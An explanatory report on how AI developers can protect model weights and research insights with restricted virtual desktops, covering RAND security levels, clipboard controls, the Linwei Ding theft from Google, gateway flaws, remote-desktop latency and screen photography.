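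The two approaches differ most over the researcher's own laptop. The CMMC exemption depends on what passes over the connection, so a personal laptop could qualify if it receives only the screen image. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban that laptop at level 3. Their stricter rule makes sense for algorithmic insights, because malware that captures the screen may get the whole secret in one image. The exemption is easier to defend for weights, since an image of the notebook contains almost none of the weight file.

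### A draft for sites that face the most capable states

A later, separate project, the SL5 Task Force, wants developers to be able to reach RAND's level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its members include security engineers from AI laboratories and government specialists. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group plans to produce a draft standard, a roadmap, and working prototypes of new security measures.

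The first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, largely rules out the kind of virtual desktop described so far. The protected network has no connection to any outside network. It can include offices in other cities, joined to the data centre by encrypted links, but people can reach it only from specially built secure areas, so a researcher cannot connect from home, whatever her clipboard settings. To enter the secure area without an escort, she needs the highest of five clearance levels, and a second cleared person must be present.

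A virtual desktop could still be useful on such a network, because it could show work from the data centre on a terminal in a distant office without storing files on the terminal. But Thiergart and colleagues count research software and the inputs and outputs of models as critical assets, along with the weights, so the researcher's plot would need protection even after it left the Weight Enclave.

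Each Weight Enclave has to stay in one building. Anything too large for its limit on outgoing traffic must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a disk carried to the next site. The paper acknowledges that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The limit is meant to work even if every other protection fails, which a clipboard setting can't be expected to do.

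The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. An administrator can change a clipboard setting in minutes, so the draft is unlikely to contain detailed rules for clipboards. It is a plan for future sites and describes some of its requirements as a significant departure from current practice, so it is poor evidence of how laboratories work today.

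### What the laboratories' involvement proves

People from AI laboratories contributed to this guidance, but that doesn't mean their employers follow it. Thiergart and colleagues thank the deputy head of information security at Anthropic and the head of information security at OpenAI, among others, but note that those named don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ran their workshop under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They also removed names from the responses and published only combined results, so even if a participant described their company's clipboard restrictions, readers couldn't tell which company it was.

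The two RAND reports give general impressions of adoption. Many experts in the 2024 study believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already use the measures in their first two levels, but their clipboard rule is at level 3. They compare level 3 with what security-conscious companies do in defence contracting and other regulated industries, which suggests that AI developers could adopt it but not that they have.

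OpenAI and Anthropic have also described their own security, OpenAI in a 2024 post about its research infrastructure and Anthropic in a 2025 report on ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels. Anthropic's report excludes some insiders from the threats it covers, so readers can infer less from it about clipboard restrictions, which most directly affect insiders with valid logins.

General claims about access control are easy to mistake for claims about virtual desktops. A laboratory might say that two people must approve any access to its weights and that it limits outgoing traffic. Both statements could be true whether its researchers use a virtual desktop, a terminal session or a notebook in the laptop's own browser. Even a statement that they use virtual desktops wouldn't show that copying is blocked, since some products allow it by default.

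To confirm a clipboard restriction, a laboratory would have to say which researchers work through a virtual desktop, in which directions it blocks copying, and who can approve an exception. The RAND studies and the SL5 draft can't confirm one, because they describe what developers should do and either anonymize or omit experts' accounts of their own companies. They are evidence that security specialists take clipboard controls seriously, but not that any named laboratory uses them.

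## Which thefts do the restrictions prevent?

Turning off every redirection and blocking the routes to the internet prevents most accidental leaks and makes large files very hard to steal. These restrictions do much less to stop someone who only needs to read the screen. The table shows how they affect seven ways a developer could lose its weights or algorithmic insights.

| Threat | Effect of the restrictions | Why |
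|---|---|---|
| Lost laptop | Prevent the theft | The laptop holds connection software but no enclave files |
| Malware on the laptop | Slow it | The malware can't fetch files, but it can record the screen and the login |
| Careless copying | Prevent most of it | Pasting or saving outside the enclave fails |
| Insider moving files | Slow it | The easy routes don't work, but she can run code and look for others |
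| Insider with a camera | Do not touch it | The camera connects to neither machine |
| Intruder who takes over a session | Slow it | He can read whatever the researcher can, but copying files out is as hard for him as for her |
| Program already running in the enclave | Do not touch it | The program doesn't use the virtual desktop |

A lost laptop is the easiest case to protect against. A thief who gets past its password finds no checkpoint on it and still needs the researcher's phone to log in to the enclave. He might find a few screenshots if the researcher's employer hasn't blocked them.

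The restrictions probably help most often against careless copying. A tired researcher who tries to paste an error message and thirty lines of training code into a public chatbot isn't looking for a way around the rule, so a failed paste usually stops her. She can still describe the code to a friend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks that technical controls alone can't address.

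Malware on the laptop can record only what the researcher opens, though over a month that may include most of her project. If it also captures her login, the attacker can start a session and open anything she can. The restrictions still make it hard for him to copy out a terabyte of data, but they don't stop him from deleting checkpoints or tampering with a training run.

Clipboard restrictions don't stop a hostile program running inside the enclave. Such a program could arrive in a plotting package that a researcher installs, and it would then have the same access to the weights as she does. It needs a network connection to send anything out, so the firewall has to block it.

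### Which assets does size protect?

A restriction that only slows a thief can still protect weights, because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (10^12 bytes). A screen of 50 lines by 100 characters shows 5,000 characters. If each character represented one byte, a thief photographing the screen would need 200 million photographs to record the file. At one photograph every five seconds, day and night, this would take almost 32 years. At the same rate, a thief could record a 2,000-line training script in 40 photographs, which would take a little over three minutes.

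Adapters fall between these two. A common kind of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of corrections to them. Suppose one part of a model is a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, about 67 million numbers. The adapter stores two thin tables, 8,192 by 8 and 8 by 8,192, and multiplying them gives a correction for the whole table. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.2 percent of the original. If the adapter corrects two such tables in each of 80 layers, the file is about 42 megabytes at two bytes per number.

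The smallest asset worth stealing may be an access key, a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password.

| Asset | Bytes or characters | Pastes of 1,000 characters | Photographs of a full screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 200 million |
| Adapter | 42 million | 42,000 | 8,400 |
| 2,000-line training script | 200,000 | 200 | 40 |
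| Page of notes | 3,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Access key | 50 | 1 | 1 |

These counts slightly understate the work for weights and adapters, which grow by about a third when a thief writes them as text.

Few people would make 42,000 pastes by hand, but at the largest clipboard size that VMware allowed in Horizon, the whole adapter would fit into one copy. The adapter's size therefore protects it only if the administrator keeps the clipboard limit small. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on, so it is worth little to a thief who can't get that model. If that model's weights are published, the thief can download them.

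The access key is more worrying, because it may give access to the storage that holds the weights, and it is short enough to copy by hand. If the storage accepts connections from outside the enclave, anyone with the key can download the terabyte of weights directly, so the file's size no longer offers much protection. But the developer can make a stolen key useless, which isn't possible with a stolen training method. The developer can cancel the key, set it to expire within hours, and have the storage accept it only from machines inside the enclave.

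Size therefore protects the full weights of a large model, and sometimes an adapter, but not a script, a page of notes or a key. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, writing that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, while insights can leak through "low-bandwidth channels, such as conversations or observable screens". A virtual desktop leaves the screen channel open because researchers need to see the screen to work.

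The small secrets can also be very valuable. The same researchers report that about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief who learns two years of such improvements could get the same result with about an eighth of the computing power.

Their main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that each person, team or system holds only part of it. This makes sense for a one-page secret, because once the page is on someone's screen, a clipboard setting can do little to stop them from taking the information, but a developer can still control how many people can open the page.

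Size also gives weights only limited protection. An eight-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up only 4 gigabytes, which one researcher could take out in four months under RAND's monthly quota. The calculation also assumes copying by hand rather than by script. Data can also leave the enclave through the screen image, so a developer that relies on the size of its weights for protection also needs to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them.

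### How Linwei Ding took Google's documents

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved documents but no weights. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as an engineer on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he started uploading confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022.

He copied the contents of Google's files into Apple Notes, an ordinary note-taking program on his company MacBook, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network. He continued until 2 May 2023 and uploaded more than 1,000 files in total.

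The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets included the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

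Google already had many of the usual controls. It required a second proof of identity at login, identified every device on its network and limited these secrets to employees whose jobs involved them, including Ding. It also had a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers. Prosecutors alleged in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* that Ding's use of notes and PDFs evaded this system, but they didn't explain why the method worked. The new PDFs may have carried none of the original documents' labels or history.

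Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his personal computer later that month.

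On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads. More than 19 months had passed since the first upload, and almost eight months since the last of that series. Google's systems had recorded the transfers, so the main failure was that nobody had recognised them as theft.

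Google also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December while Ding was in China, so he appeared to be at work. A developer that allows remote desktops only from certain offices would have to consider the same trick.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, but the trade-secret convictions stood. The judge found too little evidence that Ding, while taking the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

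On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

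### Would a restricted desktop have stopped him?

It would have blocked the route he used, provided the documents were available only inside the enclave. With the clipboard off, he couldn't have pasted their contents into Apple Notes on his laptop. He could have pasted them into a notes program on the virtual desktop and made the PDFs there, but without an internet connection he couldn't have uploaded them.

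If the virtual desktop had included a web browser and open internet access, he could have followed the same steps entirely inside the session. The clipboard rule in RAND's third security level for insights might not have stopped his first step either, because it covers only copying to unmanaged destinations and Google had issued his laptop.

A restricted desktop would have been much less effective if he had changed his method. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text are 6 million characters, or about 6 megabytes. That is 1,200 full screens, and he had more than 11 months, so he could have photographed them all at about five each working day. The text would also have used less than 1 percent of RAND's monthly quota of 1 gigabyte. Even under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, he could have transferred it in 15 hours.

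If clipboard restrictions had stopped Ding from pasting text, he might not have gone as far as photographing his screen 1,200 times. Pasting text into a notes program looks like ordinary work, and someone who does it can tell himself or an investigator that he is keeping a record of his achievements. Taking that many photographs is harder to explain. A restriction can therefore deter people even when they could get round it, but the Ding case doesn't show how often this happens.

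Putting these documents in an enclave would also have been difficult. They were design documents and specifications, which engineers need to consult while they write code, answer messages and prepare for meetings. Google would have had to move much of that work inside, along with everyone who needed the documents. A developer can more easily isolate a few checkpoints than all its internal documents, so it may guard its weights well but keep its documents in a system much like the one Ding used.

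It would have been cheaper for Google to examine its existing records more closely. This is easier with an enclave, because files can leave only through an airlock and staff have one short list of transfers to check. At an ordinary company, people upload files to online storage all day, and a thousand PDFs spread over a year may not stand out.

### One gateway for everyone

A virtual desktop can also route every researcher through the same gateway, which gives administrators one entry point to monitor and one set of logins to check. But a flaw in the gateway can expose every session at once.

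In June 2025 Citrix disclosed such a flaw in NetScaler Gateway, which many organisations place in front of their virtual desktops. An outsider with no login could make the gateway reveal fragments of its memory, which could include the session tokens of logged-in users. With a stolen token, the outsider could take over a session without a password or phone approval. Security researchers named the flaw CitrixBleed 2, after a similar one from 2023. In July the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave federal agencies one day to install the fix. Tokens stolen before the fix was installed could still work, so Citrix also told customers to end their open sessions.

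An intruder who took over a session at a weight enclave this way would still struggle to remove a checkpoint. But he could read any training notes the researcher was allowed to open, and if he stole tokens from twenty people in different teams, he could combine information that compartmentalisation was supposed to keep separate.

A more serious flaw might let an intruder run his own programs on the gateway. He could then try to reach other machines without opening a virtual desktop, so no redirection setting would apply to him. The firewall behind the gateway should let the gateway connect only to the desktops, not to the servers that hold the weights. Those servers can also require a separate login with a hardware key, so that a stolen desktop session isn't enough to open a checkpoint.

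A single gateway is also harder to repair. Taking it offline ends all sessions and interrupts everyone's work, so an administrator who expects complaints may wait until the weekend. A second gateway lets researchers keep working while the first is offline, but if both run the same software, both have the flaw and need the fix.

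## How much does delay slow notebooks and code editors?

On a virtual desktop hosted in the same city, a typed letter appears roughly 60 milliseconds after the key press, about twice the delay of an editor on the researcher's own laptop. If the server is on the other side of a continent, the letter takes about 140 milliseconds. Neither delay matters much to someone typing a line of code, but dragging a plot or scrolling through a long file gets noticeably worse. Running a cell, one of the blocks of code that make up a notebook, takes almost exactly as long as before.

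These totals are estimates. Researchers have measured how delay affects photo editing, data analysis and text terminals, but few have measured how it affects programming on a remote desktop. Most of the useful experiments date from 2000 to 2014. Remote-desktop software has changed since then but distances and human reactions have not, so the findings about people are more reliable than the timings of particular products.

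### Where the milliseconds go

The laptop takes a few milliseconds to register a key press before it sends anything over the network. If the server captures its screen thirty times a second, it picks up the new letter an average of 17 milliseconds after the notebook adds it. The laptop then waits for its next screen refresh to show the picture, which adds an average of 8 milliseconds on a display that refreshes sixty times a second.

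The table adds up these steps, using round assumptions for both machines and for the network within the city.

| Step | Same city (ms) | Across a continent (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop registers the key | 10 | 10 |
| Signal travels to the server and back | 5 | 85 |
| Notebook adds the letter | 10 | 10 |
| Server captures and compresses the change | 22 | 22 |
| Laptop decompresses the picture | 5 | 5 |
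| Laptop's screen refreshes | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 140 |

An editor running on the laptop only has to register the key, add the letter and refresh the screen, which takes 28 milliseconds. A virtual desktop adds 32 milliseconds if its server is in the same city and 112 milliseconds if it is across a continent.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A round trip to a server 20 kilometres away therefore takes only 0.2 milliseconds, so nearly all of the 5 milliseconds in the table is for the home connection, the VPN and the gateway. New York is about 4,100 kilometres from Berkeley in California, which makes the minimum round trip 41 milliseconds. *The Case for VM-Based Cloudlets in Mobile Computing* (Satyanarayanan, Bahl and colleagues, 2009) takes the table's 85 milliseconds from earlier measurements on a US university network. The measured time is longer than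 the minimum because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds time. A better route today might be faster, but even a perfect one would only bring the total down to 96 milliseconds.

An enclave's security can add delay. If the laptop and server are in the same city but the gateway that relays the session is 500 kilometres away, every signal travels an extra 1,000 kilometres each way, which adds 10 milliseconds to the round trip. Satyanarayanan and colleagues also warn that data must pass through more software when it crosses firewalls and overlay networks, which run on top of other networks as a VPN does. They expected bandwidth to keep improving but thought delay was unlikely to fall dramatically.

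Someone who types 60 words a minute, at five characters a word, presses a key every 200 milliseconds. Even on a connection across a continent, each letter appears before she presses the next key. On the 223-millisecond round trip between Pittsburgh and Hong Kong, each letter would take 278 milliseconds to appear, so the screen would always be at least one letter behind her. At 100 words a minute, keystrokes are 120 milliseconds apart, and the screen lags behind even on the connection across a continent.

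The delays don't add up while a researcher types, because the server handles one letter while the next is on its way. A 50-character line still takes her ten seconds to type, and she waits only for the last letter to appear. She loses time when she stops to look at the screen, for example to check a correction or choose from a list of suggested function names. If she does this 2,000 times a day, the virtual desktop adds about one minute of waiting when the server is in the same city and just under four minutes when it is across a continent.

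Losing four minutes a day would be worth it to protect a model that cost $100 million to train. But that figure is based on her working the same way as before and just waiting a little longer each time.

### Typing, dragging and scrolling

A delay does more harm when it interrupts a short action. *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (Liu and Heer, 2014) summarises the usual time scales from psychology. Following an animation depends on steps of about a tenth of a second, clicking a link takes about a second, and editing a line of text takes about ten seconds.

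*From Perception to Cognition* (2026), a study of meetings in virtual reality, expresses the same idea as a ratio. It divides the transmission delay by the total delay a person experiences, including the time the other person needs to think and react. The ratio is highest when people take turns counting aloud and lowest in free conversation, where they have to think about each answer. Meetings are only an analogy for programming, but the same calculation is useful there. An extra 112 milliseconds is about 1 percent of the time needed to edit a line of code. When someone drags an object and reacts to each change in 200 milliseconds, the same delay makes up more than a third of the time each correction takes.

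Dragging is therefore the worst case. When a researcher drags a line on an interactive plot to set a cut-off, she checks where the line has gone and corrects its position, and each correction has to wait for a new picture. Many remote-desktop programs draw the mouse pointer on the laptop, so the pointer moves at once and the line follows behind it.

Fitts' law, the standard formula for how long people take to point at something, can include this effect:

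time = a + (b + c × delay) × difficulty

The constants a, b and c come from measurements, and the difficulty rises as the target gets smaller or further away. Because the formula multiplies delay by difficulty, a delay that hardly matters for a large button can be annoying when the target is a thin line. *Effects of variation in system responsiveness on user performance in virtual environments* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on placing objects, including a 1993 experiment by MacKenzie and Ware in which a formula of this kind predicted people's times well. It also describes results in which a delay of just 50 milliseconds harmed performance. A researcher who needs an exact cut-off can avoid the problem by typing the number.

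Scrolling suffers for a different reason. The server has to send many large pictures in a row. Satyanarayanan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lagar-Cavilla and colleagues ran an animated 3D visualisation on a local machine and then on a remote one through VNC, a common remote-desktop system. A round trip of only 33 milliseconds reduced the frame rate considerably, although the connection had plenty of bandwidth. VNC dropped frames to keep up, which made the movement jerky. An older system called X Windows kept every frame but responded sluggishly.

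Scrolling is slow partly because VNC in its basic form sends a new picture only when the laptop requests one. With a 100-millisecond round trip, it can send about ten pictures a second. A system that sends pictures continuously can scroll smoothly with the same round trip, though the text still starts moving late. Reading a log with the page-down key works better than dragging the scroll bar because each page needs only one new picture.

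Tolia, Andersen and Satyanarayanan (2006), in *Quantifying interactive user experience on thin clients*, studied devices that mainly display what a distant server computes. They concluded that the application and the network heavily affect whether such a device is good enough. One of their tests used GIMP, a photo editor, through VNC on a fast connection. Satyanarayanan and colleagues published the response times of 3,318 interactions at each of four round-trip times, summarized below.

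| Round trip | Under 150 ms | 150 ms to 1 second | Over 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 20 ms | 96.9% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 66 ms | 81.7% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| 100 ms | 69.2% | 29.3% | 1.5% |

In the table, a response under 150 milliseconds counts as "crisp" and one between 150 milliseconds and a second as "noticeable to annoying". These labels come from older guidelines on human-computer interaction, not from the opinions of GIMP users. Satyanarayanan and colleagues write that photo editing suffers "unacceptably" at 100 milliseconds of delay, which seems harsh when more than two thirds of the responses were still crisp. The change between 20 and 66 milliseconds of delay is more informative, because hardly any actions get slower within a region, while a noticeable minority do across a continent.

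The 150-millisecond limit has since become a reference point. ITU's *Cloud computing*, a collection of standards from the UN's telecommunications agency, repeats it in an appendix on remote desktops, but notes that the material isn't specific to remote desktops and isn't part of the standard. Microsoft's 20-millisecond limit for low-level USB redirection is a design target for attached devices, not the point at which typing becomes unpleasant.

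The closest thing to a measurement of programming tools is Berkeley Lab's *Accelerating Remote Display Performance*, a set of timings from about 2008. The lab ran Matlab, a numerical computing program that includes a code editor, over a connection with a 10-millisecond round trip. With VNC, the editor window opened in 1.3 seconds and the File menu in 0.1 seconds. When Matlab sent its window over SSH instead, the same actions took 2.9 and 0.6 seconds.

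The slower results are probably due to how X Windows draws on a distant screen, which involves sending many small messages and waiting for an answer to each. If the network caused all of the 0.6 seconds, opening one menu took about 60 round trips, and the same menu would take five seconds on the connection between Berkeley and New York. A system that sends finished pictures needs far fewer round trips per action. A developer who tested only X Windows might wrongly conclude that distance rules out remote work.

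Screen delay matters least when a researcher is waiting for a notebook cell to run. Loading a one-terabyte checkpoint at 5 gigabytes a second takes 200 seconds, and the delay adds about a tenth of a second. It adds no more than that to an hour-long training test. Model researchers spend much of their day waiting like this, and the enclave's large servers probably make the waits shorter than they would be on a laptop.

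### Half a second and the data analyst

Liu and Heer tested whether delay changes what people discover, which matters more for research than the seconds they lose. Sixteen people with experience in data analysis each explored two large data sets, spending up to half an hour on each and saying aloud whatever they noticed. One data set contained 4.5 million check-ins from a social network, and the other contained 140 million records of US flights. In one of the two sessions, the software took an extra 500 milliseconds to respond to each main operation, and the participants weren't told about the delay.

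With the delay, people moved the mouse less, looked at less of the data, and made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute. They didn't stop earlier, so they apparently hadn't lost interest.

The delay affected some operations more than others. People did less "brushing", which means moving the mouse over the bars of one chart to highlight the matching data in the others. Brushing normally took 20 milliseconds, so the extra half second made it take 26 times as long. Zooming normally took a second, and the delay had no clear effect on how often people used it. People drew about as many conclusions from single charts as they did without the delay, but fewer from several charts combined, for which brushing is most useful.

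Participants who started with the delay also made fewer observations in their second session, when the software ran at full speed. They may have learned a cautious way of working and kept it. Only eight people started in each condition, so this result needs more support than the main finding. Liu and Heer cite a similar result from Google, in which a 300-millisecond delay led people to make fewer web searches, and the effect lasted for days after the delay was removed.

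Six of the 16 participants noticed no difference in speed between the sessions, and 15 thought the delay hadn't influenced them. A developer therefore can't find out whether its virtual desktop harms research just by asking the researchers. The same problem weakens some reassuring evidence from UMass Chan, where slow response isn't among the users' complaints about their virtual desktops that Zai and colleagues list.

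The delay in the experiment was more than four times the 112 milliseconds estimated above, and Liu and Heer say they weren't looking for thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show that a virtual desktop across a continent would have the same effect. Most plots in a notebook are static images. To see a different layer of the model, the researcher changes a line of code and runs the cell again. This takes seconds even without the delay, so it resembles zooming more than brushing. Interactive dashboards, which some interpretability researchers use to browse a model's activations, are more like the software in the experiment.

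Battle's doctoral thesis (2017) found that delay affected people's overall strategy for exploring data, and that the effect grew with the delay. People who already knew the subject were more susceptible. A plausible reason is that an expert who sees a pattern immediately thinks of the next thing to check, and so loses more when she has to wait. This is a concern for weight enclaves, whose users know their subject very well.

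Slower tools may occasionally help. Liu and Heer describe experiments by O'Hara and Payne in which people solving a sliding-tile puzzle planned further ahead and needed fewer moves when each move took more effort. A researcher who thinks longer before running a compute-heavy notebook cell may save computing time in the same way. But a puzzle has a known solution, whereas someone looking for the cause of a failed training run often has to try many things before she knows what to plan for.

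### Lost packets, busy servers and large monitors

The delays that annoy people most can be much longer than the average. On the route from Pittsburgh to Hong Kong, the mean round trip was 223 milliseconds and the longest was 393. Users can get used to a steady delay, but when it varies they can't tell whether the server is slow or has missed the key press. They may press the key again and delete two characters instead of one.

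Lost data causes longer interruptions. Networks send data in small packets, and some never arrive. Under TCP, the usual method for reliable connections, the sender can detect a loss quickly if later packets get through and the receiver reports the gap. Typing produces too few packets for this to work well, so the sender must wait for a timer to run out. Winstein and Balakrishnan (2012) write in *Mosh* that a terminal session over SSH usually needed at least a second to detect a lost key press.

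TCP also delivers everything in order, so the letters after the lost one wait too. Someone typing five letters a second sees the screen freeze for a second, and then about five letters appear together. If each key press travels in its own packet and 1 percent of packets get lost, this happens about every 20 seconds, which would be hard to put up with all day. Several virtual-desktop products can instead use UDP, a simpler method that lets them set their own timers and skip outdated pictures. The enclave's firewall has to permit UDP, however, and an administrator who allows only TCP may cause the freezes without knowing it.

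The server can be slow too. In 2000, Wong and Seltzer tested two remote desktop systems in *Operating System Support for Multi-User, Remote, Graphical Interaction*. Under heavy load, delays reached 100 times the shortest delay people can perceive. Modern servers are much faster, but a small virtual machine can still slow down if the researcher uses it to process a large file, because the program that sends her the screen competes with her job for the processor. Her desktop stays responsive if she sends heavy jobs to the enclave's larger servers, as in the earlier example.

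Large monitors hardly slow typing, but they can slow any action that changes the whole screen. A 4K monitor has 8.3 million pixels, four times as many as a 1920 by 1080 screen. If compression reduces the picture to one bit per pixel and the connection carries 50 megabits per second, a full 1920 by 1080 screen takes 41 milliseconds to send, a 4K screen takes 166, and two 4K screens take 332, in addition to other delays.

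Stronger compression can make a remote desktop slower. *On the Performance of Wide-Area Thin-Client Computing* (2006) compares six popular remote-desktop systems over a connection across the United States. Network delay was often the main limit on performance, and the techniques that saved bandwidth often made the systems slower overall. Compressing a picture more takes the server longer, so it helps only if it saves more time than that in sending the picture. A researcher with a slow home connection may do better with one monitor, or with a smaller desktop window while reading logs.

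### Showing a letter before the server confirms it

A program can also hide the delay by guessing what the server will do. Mosh, which Winstein and Balakrishnan developed for terminal sessions, keeps a copy of the text screen on the laptop. When the user types a letter, Mosh predicts that it will appear at the cursor and shows it there immediately. The server's response arrives one round trip later, and Mosh removes the letter if the guess was wrong.

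Mosh must avoid showing passwords, which a terminal doesn't display. After the user presses Enter, it therefore hides its predictions until the server confirms one of them. It then shows the rest and keeps predicting.

Winstein and Balakrishnan collected recordings from six users, covering about 40 hours of work and 9,986 key presses. They replayed the recordings over a 3G phone connection with a round trip of about half a second, once with SSH and once with Mosh. The median response time fell from 503 milliseconds with SSH to under 5 with Mosh. Mosh could show about 70 percent of the key presses immediately, and 0.9 percent of its predictions were wrong. The mean fell less, from 515 to 173 milliseconds, because Mosh can't predict the result of some key presses, such as one that opens the next email.

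The test replayed recordings, so it measured how quickly letters appeared but not whether people got more done. It still shows that most typing delay is avoidable when the laptop tracks what is on the screen.

A laptop connected to a virtual desktop receives only a picture of the screen. To show a typed letter before that picture updates, it would have to identify the text field, the font and the cursor position, and predict whether the code editor was about to add a closing bracket or open a list of suggestions. Mosh avoids these problems by receiving the text itself, but this means the text ends up on the laptop, as in any terminal session. Running Mosh inside the virtual desktop would keep the text in the enclave but would not reduce the delay between the desktop and the laptop.

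### Moving the editor onto the laptop

Many programmers who work on distant servers already use a more complete version of this idea. With the remote feature of Microsoft's VS Code, the editor's window runs on the laptop, while the files stay and the code runs on the server. When the researcher opens a file, the server sends its text to the laptop. She edits that copy, and the editor sends the changes back when she saves. A notebook in the laptop's own browser works in much the same way and contacts the server when she runs a cell.

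Winstein and Balakrishnan describe an early version of this approach in SUPDUP, a 1970s protocol that let users edit text on a terminal and upload the changes in batches. Only one editor ever supported this feature, because the programs on the server had to be rewritten to use it.

| | Virtual desktop | Editor window on the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A typed letter appears after | 60 to 140 ms | About 30 ms |
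| Scrolling through an open file | Waits for new pictures | Immediate |
| Running a cell | Runs on the server | Runs on the server |
| During a short loss of connection | The screen freezes | Typing in an open file still works |
| What reaches the laptop | Pictures of the screen | Source code, printed results and plots |

The editor on the laptop responds faster because the server sends it text, but this means source code leaves the enclave. The laptop's copy may then reach other programs. For example, an extension that suggests code might send the open file to the extension's maker.

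VS Code usually connects to the server over SSH and can download files from it, including the weights if the server can read them. A developer who wants both quick typing and protected weights therefore has to edit on a separate machine from the ones that hold the model.

With that separation, the exchange is acceptable when the code isn't secret. A charting tool or an evaluation that the developer plans to publish can be kept on an ordinary managed laptop. RAND's first two security levels for algorithmic insights would allow this for most research code. The exchange makes little sense for a new training method or a notebook full of results.

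The researcher could also write code on her laptop, send it into the enclave through a one-way route, and view the results on the virtual desktop. Only pictures would then reach the laptop from the enclave. But debugging means making many small changes and running the code after each one. If each transfer takes ten seconds and she makes 60 a day, she loses ten minutes, more than twice the four minutes she lost to the continental delay. This arrangement suits someone who writes a long program and runs it a few times, but for an afternoon of small experiments she would do better to type in the virtual desktop.

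When the data centre is across the continent, a developer can get most of the speed without sending text to laptops by placing the virtual desktops near the researchers. A researcher's desktop runs on a guarded server in her city, and she opens the notebook in that desktop's browser. The browser displays her typing without contacting the data centre, so each letter appears after 60 milliseconds instead of 140. Only running cells and opening or saving files require a round trip to the data centre.

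The source code then leaves the data centre but stays inside the enclave, which now has two sites joined by an encrypted link. The developer has to guard both buildings and still limit how much data leaves the weight servers before any of it reaches the link. That may be worth the expense for a team of fifty, but if only one researcher has moved to another coast, the developer would probably leave her to work with the delay.

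## What can a camera take from the screen, and what limits it?

A virtual desktop has to show the researcher a readable screen, wherever it runs. She can photograph that screen with a phone, and no software setting on the server or the laptop stops her. In three recent cases, courts or claimants described people using this screen-photography gap to take chip-making secrets and customer records.

A developer can prevent photographs of the screen by keeping cameras away from it. If it can't do that, it can still deter people by making them expect to get caught, or collect evidence that helps trace a photograph afterwards. Most software sold for this problem is meant to deter people or trace photographs.

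### Why screenshot blocking has no effect on a phone

A program takes a screenshot by getting a copy of the screen from the laptop's operating system. The connection program for a virtual desktop can mark its window as protected, so that the copy shows a black rectangle in place of the window. The same setting usually blanks the window when the researcher shares her screen in a video call.

The display has to show the real picture for the researcher to work. A phone camera records the light from the display without sending the laptop a request, so the operating system has nothing to block. Encrypting the signal between the laptop and an external monitor doesn't help either, because the monitor must decrypt the picture to show it.

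Screenshot blocking is still worth turning on. It stops a researcher from saving a screenshot of a plot to her laptop for a presentation and forgetting it is there. Malware that uses the ordinary screenshot functions also captures only a blank screen. A dishonest researcher has to hold a phone up to her monitor instead of pressing a key, which colleagues may notice if she works in an office.

A photograph captures less than a file does. It records a chart without the underlying values, and a page of code without the other files the code needs. But a photograph may be enough to capture a page of notes on a training method. A large model's weights are too big to photograph as text, but a screen can show data more densely than text does, so the limit on what leaves the weight servers also matters for preventing theft by camera.

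### The photographs of TSMC's 2-nanometre process

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, lost details of its most advanced manufacturing process when they were photographed with a phone. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, which supplies TSMC with equipment. He wanted information that would help his new employer sell TSMC more etching machines for the 2-nanometre process.

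The news site Domino Theory describes two of Chen's meetings. In August 2023, Chen met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in an external meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a confidential file on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it. In May 2025, Chen visited another TSMC employee, Ko Yi-ping, at home. Ko opened a file over a remote connection, and Chen photographed it.

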